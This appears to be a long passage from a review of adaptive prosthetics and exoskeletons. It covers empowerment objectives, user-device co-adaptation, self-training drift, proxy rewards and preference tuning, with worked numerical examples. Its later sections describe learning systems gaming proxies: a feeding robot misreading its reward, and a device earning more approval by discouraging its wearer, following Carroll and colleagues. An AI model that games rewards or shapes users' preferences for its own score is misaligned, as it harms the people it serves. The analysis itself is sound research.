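When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering lander can still go in many directions, unlike a landed one, so the copilot prevented the landing the player was attempting. Achieving many ordinary goals also reduces a person's options. For example, putting down a cup and letting go reduces what the hand can do with it next. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have fewer choices of holiday after having a child, which is no reason for an assistant to discourage them from having one.

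A user can also have control over things that don't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one setting, the person can flip one of seven switches at each step, or do nothing, but the switches have nothing to do with the goals. Eight choices at each step give 8³ = 512 possible histories, which is 9 bits of empowerment. In the other setting, the switches are frozen, but the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, which is 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would choose the first setting, even though its switches are useless. By the same logic, it could prefer a prosthetic hand with finely adjustable fingers to one with a few reliable grips.

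People may also prefer to leave routine steps to the device. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to complete predictable text and stop where the programmer was likely to face a real choice. Of the 18 people who tried it, 78% preferred it to an untrained model that made longer suggestions. A prosthetic hand that adjusted its own fingers once the wearer had chosen to grip would divide the work similarly. MIMI's one-step score could be lower for such a hand, because its fingers would move without a command.

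Increasing one person's control can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment left the bystander with less control than a randomly moving assistant did in 27% to 56% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. For assistants that inferred the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%. Including the bystander's empowerment in the assistant's objective reduced the harm, but the user then achieved less. A wheelchair-mounted arm could create the same conflict between its user and a carer working beside it.

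### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring which goals a person could achieve, instead of how many outcomes they could cause. For each possible goal g, let C_g be the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ Σ C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. If we ignore delay, a hand that can make two grips without fail scores log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A hand that can make four grips but succeeds only half the time scores log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0, so the reliable hand wins. A hand that always does the opposite earns nothing for either of its movements, unless its wearer has learned to reverse the commands.

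In theory, this measure deals with both the useless switches and the rewired interface, but it hasn't been tested in a user study. The device needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the wearer would act to reach each one, though it doesn't need to know which goal the wearer currently has. For a muscle-controlled hand, that model has to include the EMG the wearer produces when trying to close the hand. A calibration session records this EMG, and drift then changes it.

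## When the user and the device both learn

Some of the drift that spoils a calibration comes from the user's response to the device. Suppose a prosthetic hand often rotates when its wearer tries to close it. The wearer may find that tensing harder helps, and keep doing it. The controller's behavior has then changed the EMG for "close". If the controller is also updating, its behavior will soon change again. Researchers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation.

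A user who is also learning breaks an assumption behind many methods for learning without a visible reward. Interaction-grounded learning, for example, depends on control signals coming from a fixed distribution and reactions keeping their meaning, but both change as the user learns. Someone who tensed after every mistake in the first week may stay relaxed and try again by the fourth. A reward decoder that had learned to treat a relaxed forearm as a sign of success would then count those mistakes as successes. The replay test of X2T, the gaze-typing system, suggested that users change their control signals within a single session.

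### Two learners correcting one error

A very small model shows how two good learners can make a bad pair. Suppose the wearer wants the hand to close at speed 1. The muscle signal has strength u and the decoder multiplies it by d, so the hand moves at speed u·d and the error is e = 1 − ud. After each attempt, both sides correct themselves at the same time:

u ← u + αed
d ← d + βeu

α is the user's learning rate and β is the device's. Multiplying the two new values gives ud + e(αd² + βu²), plus a term in e² that is tiny when the error is small. The next error is therefore about e × (1 − αd² − βu²), or e × (1 − α − β) near u = d = 1.

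With α = β = 1.2, either learner does well alone. It overcorrects slightly, so each error is −0.2 times the last one and soon disappears. When both learn, the factor is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and the error grows. Starting from u = 1 and d = 0.9, the full equations give:

| Updates so far | Error if only the device learns | Error if both learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | −0.020 | −0.130 |
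| 2 | 0.004 | 0.197 |
| 3 | −0.001 | −0.230 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.356 |

When the hand is 10% too slow, each learner corrects for slightly more than the whole error, so their combined correction is more than twice what is needed. The error grows at first, but it stays bounded because the approximation fails far from the target. The hand ends up alternating between speeds of about 0.53 and 1.30.

The user and device are stable near u = d = 1 if α + β is less than 2, and they converge fastest if the sum is 1. The right learning rate for the device therefore depends on the user's rate, which the designer doesn't know and which probably changes with practice.

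Stability also depends on where the pair has settled, because any u and d whose product is 1 give the right speed. Suppose both learning rates are 0.6. At u = d = 1, the factor is −0.2 and learning is stable. But if the wearer has got used to tensing hard, so that u = 2 and d = 0.5, the factor is 1 − 0.15 − 2.4 = −1.55, and the same rates make learning unstable. The pair u = d = −1 also gives the right speed, because the user gives the opposite command and the device inverts it, as some people learned to do with MIMI's inverted mouse.

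### Effort, and who adapts to whom

People also care about how hard they have to work, so *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes the user and the decoder as two players in a game. In the one-dimensional version, the user minimises e² + λu² and the decoder minimises e² + λd², where λ is the penalty on effort.

With λ = 0.5, the learning rates no longer add up, and each side settles as long as its own rate is moderate. With λ = 0, they add up as before, and u and d can drift among the equally good pairs. But the penalty also slows the hand to a speed of 1 − λ, so with λ = 0.5 it closes at half the speed the wearer wanted.

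Madduri explains that the ratio of the user's learning rate to the device's can also determine whether such a game reaches a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own action. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by choosing its action with the other's response in mind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the user contributes effort h and the device contributes m. Both want h + m to equal 1, and each pays a cost of (1 − h − m)² plus the square of its own effort:

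| | User's effort | Device's effort | Total | User's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither leads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| User leads, device follows quickly | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Device leads, user follows | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

When the device responds quickly, a user who eases off loses little speed because the device makes up part of the difference, so the user eases off further. That may suit a tired wearer, but it would be a poor result in rehabilitation, where patients are meant to exert themselves. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) quotes the engineer Sam Burden on the opposite possibility, an interface that draws out muscle activity a patient would otherwise find hard to produce.

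Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden applied the idea to people using adaptive machines, and the title of their 2023 paper states the result: *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. But an equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the user. All three rows of the table show equilibria, and the user's cost is 60% higher in the third than in the second.

### How fast should the device adapt?

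Experiments with muscle signals (EMG) confirm that a device can adapt too fast. In *Directional Forgetting for Stable Co-Adaptation in Myoelectric Control*, Yeung, Farina and Vujaklija (2019) tested five able-bodied beginners who steered a cursor with 16 channels of forearm EMG. During adaptation runs, if someone hadn't reached a target after five seconds, the software treated their current EMG as an attempt to reach it and adjusted the decoder.

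A forgetting factor controlled the speed of adaptation. New data arrived every 40 milliseconds, and each new piece multiplied the weight of the old data by this factor. With continuous updating, old data would lose half their weight in about 5.5 seconds at a factor of 0.995 and in about 0.7 seconds at 0.96. In a 2015 experiment by Hahne and colleagues, which Yeung and colleagues took as their starting point, co-adaptation improved control for people born without part of an arm. But with a factor of 0.96, the decoder could fit the latest target so closely that the user could no longer steer to most of the others.

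Yeung's version, directional forgetting, discards old data only where new data replace them. Correcting a movement to the right then does less damage to what the decoder has learned about moving up. After each adaptation run, participants tried to reach 16 targets with the decoder held still:

| Decoder | Targets reached |
|---|---|
| Original, first test | 51% |
| Original, last test | 74% |
| Directional forgetting, 0.995 | 85% |
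| Directional forgetting, 0.97 | 64% |
| Directional forgetting, 0.95 | 63% |
| Directional forgetting, 0.93 | 70% |
| Ordinary forgetting, 0.995 | 80% |

Three of the five adapted decoders did worse than the original did after practice alone. The comparison is a little unfair to the adapted decoders, because the original's 74% came from the final run, when everyone had the most practice. The numbers are also small, with five people and 16 targets each, so the gap between 85% and 80% is four targets. Still, with directional forgetting, people could steer around the screen even at the fastest setting. Yeung and colleagues cite a similar 2018 finding by Couraud and colleagues, that local adjustments to a muscle mapping gave faster and more stable co-adaptation than a fixed rate for the whole mapping.

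Madduri tested slow and fast decoder adaptation with 14 people who had no known motor disorders. In sixteen five-minute trials, they followed a moving target with a cursor controlled through 64 electrodes on the forearm. The decoder started with random settings. About every 18 seconds, the software computed the best decoder for the latest data and mixed it with the current one. The slow version kept 75% of the current decoder at each update, and the fast version kept 25%. After three updates, which took less than a minute, the starting settings still made up 42% of the slow decoder but less than 2% of the fast one.

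People tracked the target better when the decoder adapted slowly, and they improved more within each trial. Madduri also estimated each person's mapping from what they saw to what their muscles did. This mapping changed less when the decoder adapted fast, perhaps because the decoder was changing too quickly for people to learn it. Changing the decoder's effort penalty affected how much effort people made but not their accuracy, which fits the game model.

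It is unclear how closely the device's learning rate must match the user's. In simulations, *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* found that a relatively broad range of device rates worked for a given user. Users of brain interfaces seem to cope best with adaptation when it is occasional. According to the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, fully retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, but users whose decoder is adjusted occasionally show signs of skill similar to those of users with a fixed decoder. The doctoral thesis *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026) found that the decoder's adaptation settings governed how fast people learned in a task that combined continuous tracking with discrete choices.

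### Which of them learned?

When performance improves, it is hard to tell whether the user's learning, the device's learning, or both caused it. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* distinguishes cases where the user and device perform better by learning together from cases where both change but perform no better than if only one had learned. These cases are hard to tell apart in experiments.

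Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, applies this worry to the work of Madduri and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They estimated the user's mapping by fitting a straight-line relation between the task state and the EMG. But the decoder affects which states the user encounters, so changing it can change the estimate even if the user keeps following the same rule. Suppose someone's muscle signal equals the cursor's distance from the target in centimetres, up to a maximum of 1. The fitted slope is 1 if the cursor is usually half a centimetre away, but 0.5 if a worse decoder usually leaves it 2 centimetres away.

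Waggoner's formal proof covers the reverse case, a user whose changes cancel out within each measuring window. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in a real person, so a response that levels off, as in the example, is the more practical concern. That possibility weakens the explanation that fast adaptation stopped people learning, without affecting the finding that they tracked better with slow adaptation.

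Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder and measuring how the person responds, or running longer experiments and resetting the decoder less often. A trial of an adaptive prosthesis faces the same difficulty, because wearers improve with practice even when the device doesn't adapt.

### Learning from its own guesses

In the experiments of Yeung and Madduri, the software had access to the target. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* points out that this kind of adaptation may not be feasible when the user's goal is less clear. A device in daily use can instead label new signals with its own predictions, usually only the confident ones, and retrain on them. This method, called self-training, can make an error permanent because the device may retrain on its own wrong predictions.

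Suppose a classifier sorts EMG signals by a single number. Signals for "rotate" average 2 and signals for "close" average 8, so the boundary is at 5. Then an electrode shifts, and trying to close the hand produces a 4. The classifier labels these signals "rotate" and retrains on those labels. If half the examples of "rotate" are now 2s and half are 4s, their average rises to 3 and the boundary moves to 5.5. Before retraining, a 4 was twice as close to the average for "rotate" as to the average for "close". Now it is four times as close, so the classifier makes the same error with more confidence.

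The same drift does no harm if it happens slowly. Suppose the signal for "close" falls from 8 to 7, 6, 5 and 4, and the classifier retrains after each step. The boundary drops to 4.5, then 4, then 3.5, so the signal stays above it. Daily updates helped the brain-implant decoder in Wilson's simulation for much the same reason.

*Recalibration of myoelectric control with active learning* describes how confidence thresholds are usually used: the prosthesis moves only if the predicted probability is high enough. This can prevent doubtful movements, but if a self-training device uses such a threshold to select its training data, it discards signals near the decision boundary, which often carry the earliest evidence of drift, and keeps the confident mistakes.

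The wearer's adaptation can hide the problem. If only a very hard clench now closes the hand, the wearer will clench hard, and the device will collect more and more examples in which a hard clench means "close". Its predictions will match the wearer's intentions almost perfectly, even as the wearer's arm gets tired. Nothing pushes either of them back toward the lighter contraction unless the training penalizes the wearer's effort.

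Sensinger and colleagues explored ways to adapt EMG pattern recognition in 2009, and more recent evidence on learning without labels is encouraging. *Online Unsupervised Adaptation of Latent Representation for Myoelectric Control during User-Decoder Co-Adaptation* (2025) reports that an unlabelled method improved robustness about as much as labelled ones did. After an electrode shift, once the decoder had adapted, people took about as long to move cups with a prosthetic hand as they had before the shift. This result matters because a sudden shift is the hard case in the example above. However, good performance soon after adaptation doesn't rule out errors that build up over months of self-training.

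Other methods adapt without guessing the intended movement. Yeung and colleagues describe work that separates EMG into a few underlying patterns of muscle activity, which may allow adaptation during any movement. The body-machine framework adapts an interface without information about the task. In a related study, people controlled a non-linear interface more efficiently after it adapted, and they also got better at reaching.

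### Telling the user what the device expects

So far, the user has had to work out what the device has learned by watching what it does, but the device could signal this directly. Pilarski and colleagues use the term "communicative capital" for the shared means of communication that a person and a device build up as they interact. A wearer who gives a controller clearer signals because they know it is learning is already using some of this capital. Pilarski and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous tests.

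The simplest version is Pavlovian signalling, in which the device learns to predict an event and gives a fixed signal whenever the prediction passes a threshold. Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2014) tested it with five able-bodied people in *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*. The participants wore blindfolds and listened to music while using a joystick to move a robotic arm from side to side in a box, trying to approach the walls without touching them. A motor on the participant's shoulder vibrated either when the arm hit a wall or when the software predicted a heavy load on the arm's motor within about 0.6 seconds.

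Predictive warnings led to significantly less load than vibrations triggered by contact did. But all participants did the predictive task last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also froze the predictions before the test, avoiding a problem that arises when the device keeps learning.

The problem is that a successful warning prevents the collision that would have confirmed the prediction. Suppose the device predicts a collision with a strength of 1, warns the user whenever the prediction is above 0.4, and lowers the prediction by a tenth of its current value after every approach that ends safely. If the user always heeds the warning, the prediction falls to 0.39 after nine approaches. On the next approach, the device gives no warning and the arm hits the wall.

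Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023), in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, looked for a way to keep safe stops from erasing the device's prediction of a wall. They expected success from off-policy learning, which tries to predict what would happen if the arm kept going, even when it turns back. In automated tests, however, the arm hit the walls more often with this method than with the better of two ordinary methods. It helped to add a look-ahead, in which the device bases its warning on the prediction for a position further along the arm's path, so that a safe stop short of the wall does not erase the prediction for the wall itself.

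Looking two positions ahead was enough for the automated arm, but not for the one human participant, who needed time to hear the warning and respond. Looking four positions ahead worked better, with one contact in 50 back-and-forth movements in the trial shown. A device that learns from reactions to its mistakes could forget in the same way, because it has fewer mistakes to learn from as it improves.

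Users also have to decide whether to trust a signal that is still improving. In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) paired one participant, a member of the research team, with two agents that warned of a recurring hazard. When the hazard came at regular intervals, one agent gave useful warnings after the second hazard and the other only after the sixth or seventh. The participant nearly always waited for the faster learner's signal, but often moved before the slower one's, relying on his own sense of timing. His overall score did not clearly differ between the two agents. The evidence is weak because it comes from one informed participant, but it suggests that wearers may be less willing to rely on a prosthesis's later signals if its early ones were poor.

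### Training the person instead

If people learn so readily, it may be better to keep the decoder fixed and help them learn to use it. Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour (2019), in *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control*, cite evidence that people adapt to EMG classifiers and improve with experience. Yeung's participants did so with an unchanged decoder. A fixed decoder also lets wearers keep relying on what has worked before.

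In *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements*, Hodossy and Farina (2026) trained a simulated user with 39 muscles to operate a fixed EMG decoder. The decoder started at 91% accuracy on recorded signals. The simulated user raised this to 97% by continuing from the movements it already knew. Simulated users that started from scratch reached 95% if they could not observe the decoder's output and 98% if they could. Training took well over 100 million steps, far more practice than a person could manage, so the result shows what is possible with a fixed decoder but gives little indication of how quickly a person would reach these accuracies.

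Seeing the decoder's output helps real people too. Yang and colleagues built a display that shows the wearer's EMG as a moving point in the classifier's own space, among coloured clusters of calibration data. A person can see directly that "close" lies too near "rotate" and try a more distinct contraction. Over ten sessions, six people trained with this display and six with a virtual arm that only showed the chosen movement. The figures are for test tasks completed:

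| Session | Movements besides rest | With the display | With the virtual arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 62% | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 97% | 78% |
| 7 | 6 | 92% | 86% |
| 8 | 8 | 86% | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 92% | 66% |

The display helped most just after Yang and colleagues added the last two movements. It may have worked partly by giving the classifiers better examples, as well as by teaching people. In the final session, people who had the display recalibrated movements 6.5 times on average, compared with 1.3 times in the other group. After a 30-day break, the eleven people who returned showed no significant difference between the groups, so the advantage apparently needs regular practice to last.

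Training also cannot solve every problem. Users can partly compensate for changed signals when the hand responds continuously, because they can see the effect of each small correction. With a classifier, the hand's response changes only when the signal crosses a boundary, so users cannot see whether smaller corrections are helping. Some people, including those born without the limb, may find it hard to produce certain combinations of muscle activity.

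Yang and colleagues propose that software make frequent small adjustments and that the wearer occasionally make larger ones with the help of the display. The evidence from Yeung and Madduri suggests that the automatic adjustments should be slow, so that the decoder shown on the display is still roughly the one the wearer will use the next day.

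## How a device comes to optimise the wrong signal

Slow adaptation can keep a prosthesis stable, but the device may still learn something its wearer does not want. The device cannot measure the latent reward directly, so it optimises a measurable proxy, such as a count of deletions or a decoder's output. Problems arise when the device can raise the proxy without helping the user, or when the proxy rises because the user has changed.

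### When the user stops correcting

The simplest failure needs no learning at all. Suppose a prosthetic hand makes the right movement 70% of the time and counts every uncorrected movement as a success, as X2T did with words that people left undeleted. In the morning the wearer corrects 95% of the errors. By evening the wearer is tired and corrects half of them:

| Per 100 movements | Morning | Evening |
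|---|---|---|
| Right movements | 70 | 70 |
| Errors the wearer corrects | 28.5 | 15 |
| Errors the wearer lets pass | 1.5 | 15 |
| Apparent success | 71.5% | 85% |

If v is the true success rate and c is the share of errors that the wearer corrects, the apparent success rate is 1 − c(1 − v). It rises when the hand gets better, but also when the wearer gives up correcting errors.

This can make the hand worse. If the device tries a new policy in the evening that is right only 60% of the time, its apparent success is 80%, which is higher than the morning's 71.5%, so the device adopts it. Alternating the two policies at random within the same hour would fix this comparison, because the old policy would then score 85%, but only if the wearer corrects both policies' errors equally often. If the new policy's errors are harder to notice and the wearer corrects only 30% of them, it scores 88% and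 the device still adopts it.

All of this is calculation, and I know of no study that has measured how a prosthesis wearer's corrections decline over a day. X2T's participants gave almost perfectly accurate feedback, but for less than an hour. Exoskeleton researchers do treat fatigue as a practical limit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, argue that long tuning sessions tire users and make the optimisation less effective.

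### A decoder that passes its tests

A reward decoder can also latch on to something that merely accompanies success. The best evidence comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, who trained simulated robots, two of which performed assistive tasks. Software compared pairs of attempts and stated which was better. A neural network then learned a reward r under which the probability of preferring attempt B to attempt A is

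e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The network learned from 52,326 comparisons. Tien and colleagues tested it on comparisons it had not seen, then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one:

| Task | Unseen comparisons judged correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
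| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the example attempts at the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the spoon moved towards the mouth and kept rising after the spoon had passed it, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In a simplified version of this reward, a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth scores −10, a spoon at the mouth scores 0 and a spoon 10 centimetres behind it scores +10.

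The learned reward gave the bad feeding policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129, so poor training of the robot does not explain the failure. The error did not show up in the unseen comparisons because they came from the same kinds of attempt as the training data, and optimisation took the robot outside that range. Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse, and in the reaching task performance fell almost in proportion to their number.

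This kind of confusion can occur even when the reward is visible. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right during training and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

Effort could be the misleading input on a prosthesis. Suppose a decoder learns from an afternoon in which the wearer drops nothing that a relaxed forearm means success, and other reactions from that afternoon fit the rule. Holding a full bottle takes effort, which ends when the bottle falls, so a device that optimises for a relaxed forearm can score well by letting go. Surprise or arm position could mislead a decoder in the same way. Nobody appears to have observed this in a device in use, though Rusev's satisfaction decoder came close, since it lost much of its accuracy without the instructed movement.

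Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and repeatedly asking for feedback as the policy changes. This is easy in simulation, but a wearer would have to drop the bottle before the decoder could learn from it, and would have to react in a way that the decoder did not again classify as success.

### Wishes the device cannot represent

More feedback does not help if the device cannot represent what the user cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because cups should stay close to the table. The robot cannot represent a preference about height above the table, so it interprets the pushes as evidence of some other preference.

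Their remedy is to make the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the person. If C_θ(u) is the cost of the input u for someone with wish θ, the model says that

P(u | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β C_θ(u)).

The robot's model predicts that people will act almost perfectly on the wish when β is large, and that their inputs will be random when β is 0. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ.

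To see the difference, suppose with invented numbers that a wheelchair-mounted arm considers only two wishes, speed and a level cup. The user can push it in three ways:

| Push | Cost if the user wants speed | Cost if the user wants a level cup |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 1 |
| Upright | 1 | 0 |
| Down | 1 | 0.8 |

The user pushes down, which neither wish explains well. With β fixed at 5, one push still raises the probability of "level cup" from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%, even though the user never meant that. If the arm instead starts with equal odds on β = 0 and β = 5, one push makes β = 0 about 96% likely and raises "level cup" only to 51%.

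Bobu and colleagues tested the approach with people's demonstrations and physical corrections on a robot arm with seven joints. The approach limits the damage, but the robot cannot infer from a low β what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot with a richer list of wishes will often find one that fits a given input fairly well, and will treat the remaining mismatch as noise. With signals as noisy as EMG, a prosthesis could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real corrections.

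### A knee that reaches the wrong target

In the examples so far, the device wrongly inferred what the user wanted, but with powered knees the designers choose the objective themselves. In *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wen, Brandt and colleagues tuned 12 settings of a powered knee so that it followed a target motion. Their two participants, one of whom had an amputation, reached the target motion after an average of 300 gait cycles, or about ten minutes of walking.

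The same research group later called its own targets "subjectively prescribed" and unrealistic across different users and tasks (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*). They had the prosthesis copy the wearer's other knee instead, in simulations and with two able-bodied people. This target is personal but still a proxy, because the other leg may itself be compensating for the prosthesis.

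The newest version works quickly on a commercial product. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, tuned four settings of Össur's Power Knee for three people without disabilities, who wore it on an adapter. The reward after each adjustment was

r = −(Σ xᵢ² + 0.3 Σ aⱼ²),

where the aⱼ are the changes to the settings and each xᵢ is the error in one feature of the knee's motion, such as its greatest bend while the leg swings. All four trials succeeded after 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. The average error in each feature fell by 64% to 90%.

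Liu and colleagues divide each error by half of that feature's permitted range. Because the ranges differ, the formula weights the four features unequally, though it appears to treat them equally. An error of 4.5 degrees incurs a penalty of 1 point if it affects the smallest bend during the swing, but only 0.05 if it affects the largest. The tuning cannot determine whether this weighting matches what matters to someone trying not to trip.

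In two trials, one participant walked with targets of 63 and 50 degrees for the knee's greatest bend during the swing. The knee ended at 67.3 and 49.5 degrees, and both trials counted as successes. The tuning evidently works, but it will produce whichever gait the designer specifies. Liu and colleagues say that their criteria test whether the knee reaches its target and do not establish the best gait for a patient.

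Evidence suggests that a normal knee motion leaves other problems unsolved. In *Human-prosthesis cooperation*, Fylstra, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied four people with above-knee amputations and seven without. They tuned the knee towards a normal motion while a screen prompted participants to stand longer on the prosthetic side, where people with amputations tend to spend too little time. All the participants did so while prompted, but in a later test without the prompt, the tuned settings supported a longer stance and a more even gait in only a few. This may be partly because the wearer controls when the foot lands and leaves the ground, and knee settings cannot fully determine that timing.

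Huang, a senior researcher in this group, has since worked on tuning prosthetic knees to users' preferences and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee--Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) cites both lines of work.

### Saving energy and feeling comfortable

Many exoskeleton researchers optimise metabolic cost, the energy a person uses while walking, which they estimate from breathing. It is a better proxy than a knee angle because people tend to save energy. It has also worked well on able-bodied people. In one study, tuned assistance at one ankle reduced the energy they used to walk by an average of 24%.

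Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, could not repeat this success with five people who had below-knee amputations. They tried five kinds of controller. The best optimised setting used 3.5% less energy than a generic one, when the measurement error is 2% to 3%, and the worst used 9.1% more. For two participants, they also adjusted the ankle by asking what felt good during walking. The figures are in watts per kilogram:

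| Controller | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Own everyday prosthesis | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| Generic settings | 3.07 | 4.12 |
| Optimised for energy | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| Adjusted in conversation | 3.50 | 4.36 |

The settings adjusted in conversation required the most energy and did not reliably satisfy people. The first participant found them comfortable at the start but said they did not feel good later, and the second complained of too little push-off.

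The first participant then tried a series of settings in an optimisation for comfort, walking with each for 23 seconds and comparing it with the previous one. At the end he ranked the optimised setting last of three, called it "too passive" and preferred the setting where the search had started. This is only one person, but it shows that a preference after 23 seconds can be a poor proxy for a preference after a longer walk.

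People differ in how much help they want from an exoskeleton, but each person's preference is fairly consistent. In Ingraham, Remy and Rouse's *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (2022), 24 people without disabilities adjusted the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton by feel, without knowing what the controls did. Their preferred peak torque (turning force) ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres. Each person's choices varied by only about 1.7 newton-metres, and they took 105 seconds on average to settle on one. Nobody chose the maximum torque, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings* (2022), so an objective that always increased assistance would have suited none of them. Height and weight, which experts commonly use for tuning, did not affect the choice, according to the University of Michigan's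 *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

That experiment did not measure energy, so it could not show whether comfort and efficiency conflict. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, in which 11 healthy people tuned four timings of a hip exoskeleton in about 11 minutes. Walking with their chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than walking with the motors inactive. Shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change this reduction. Comfort and efficiency were compatible in this study, but energy measurements alone could not have identified the settings that people chose.

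A prosthesis tuned only to reduce energy use may not suit its user. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) gave seven people with below-knee amputations a dial that controlled the stiffness of the ankle. The stiffness they preferred made the motion of their two legs most alike, but it had no significant correlation with the energy they used. Clites and colleagues warn that optimising a narrow set of measures risks sacrificing whatever the designers left out. This happened in Lunar Lander, where MIMI's score fell when an assistant prevented crashes.

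Newer methods therefore optimise preference directly. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, had users compare pairs of gaits, because people compare more easily and reliably than they score. A 2026 method by Liu, Li and colleagues tunes six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of such comparisons, and its predictions agreed with users' preferences 90.7% of the time in validation. An earlier method needed 50 rounds for four settings. Fewer rounds tire users less, but a comparison still records only what the user feels during the trial.

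### A device that changes what its user wants

Preferences also change with use. Ingraham's beginners came to prefer more torque as they gained experience, so a device that had fixed their first choice as its objective would have kept giving them less than they wanted. But a device that updates its objective as the user's preferences change could increase its reward by influencing those preferences.

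Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem by letting the reward depend on the person's current state of mind, θₜ, which the device's actions can alter. A device that collects approval as it goes then maximises

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

so each action earns whatever the person, as they are at that moment, thinks of it. Carroll and colleagues put TAMER, a method for training agents with a person's live approval, in this category.

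Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prosthetic hand opens and closes well but rotates badly. While the wearer keeps trying to rotate it, approval averages 0.7 a week. If the hand becomes even worse at rotating for one week, approval falls to 0.4 and the wearer stops trying. From then on, the wearer asks only for movements that work, and approval averages 0.9:

| Weeks counted | Total if the wearer keeps trying | Total if the wearer gives up |
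|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

Discouraging the wearer earns the device more reward over three weeks or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a device that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. A contextual bandit does not plan ahead, but a manufacturer that chose between software versions by wearers' approval after three months could unintentionally select for the same effect.

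Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases people at first but later makes them lose trust, so only a system that plans further ahead learns to avoid it. Asking people at the end how satisfied they are doesn't help either, because by then the wearer has given up.

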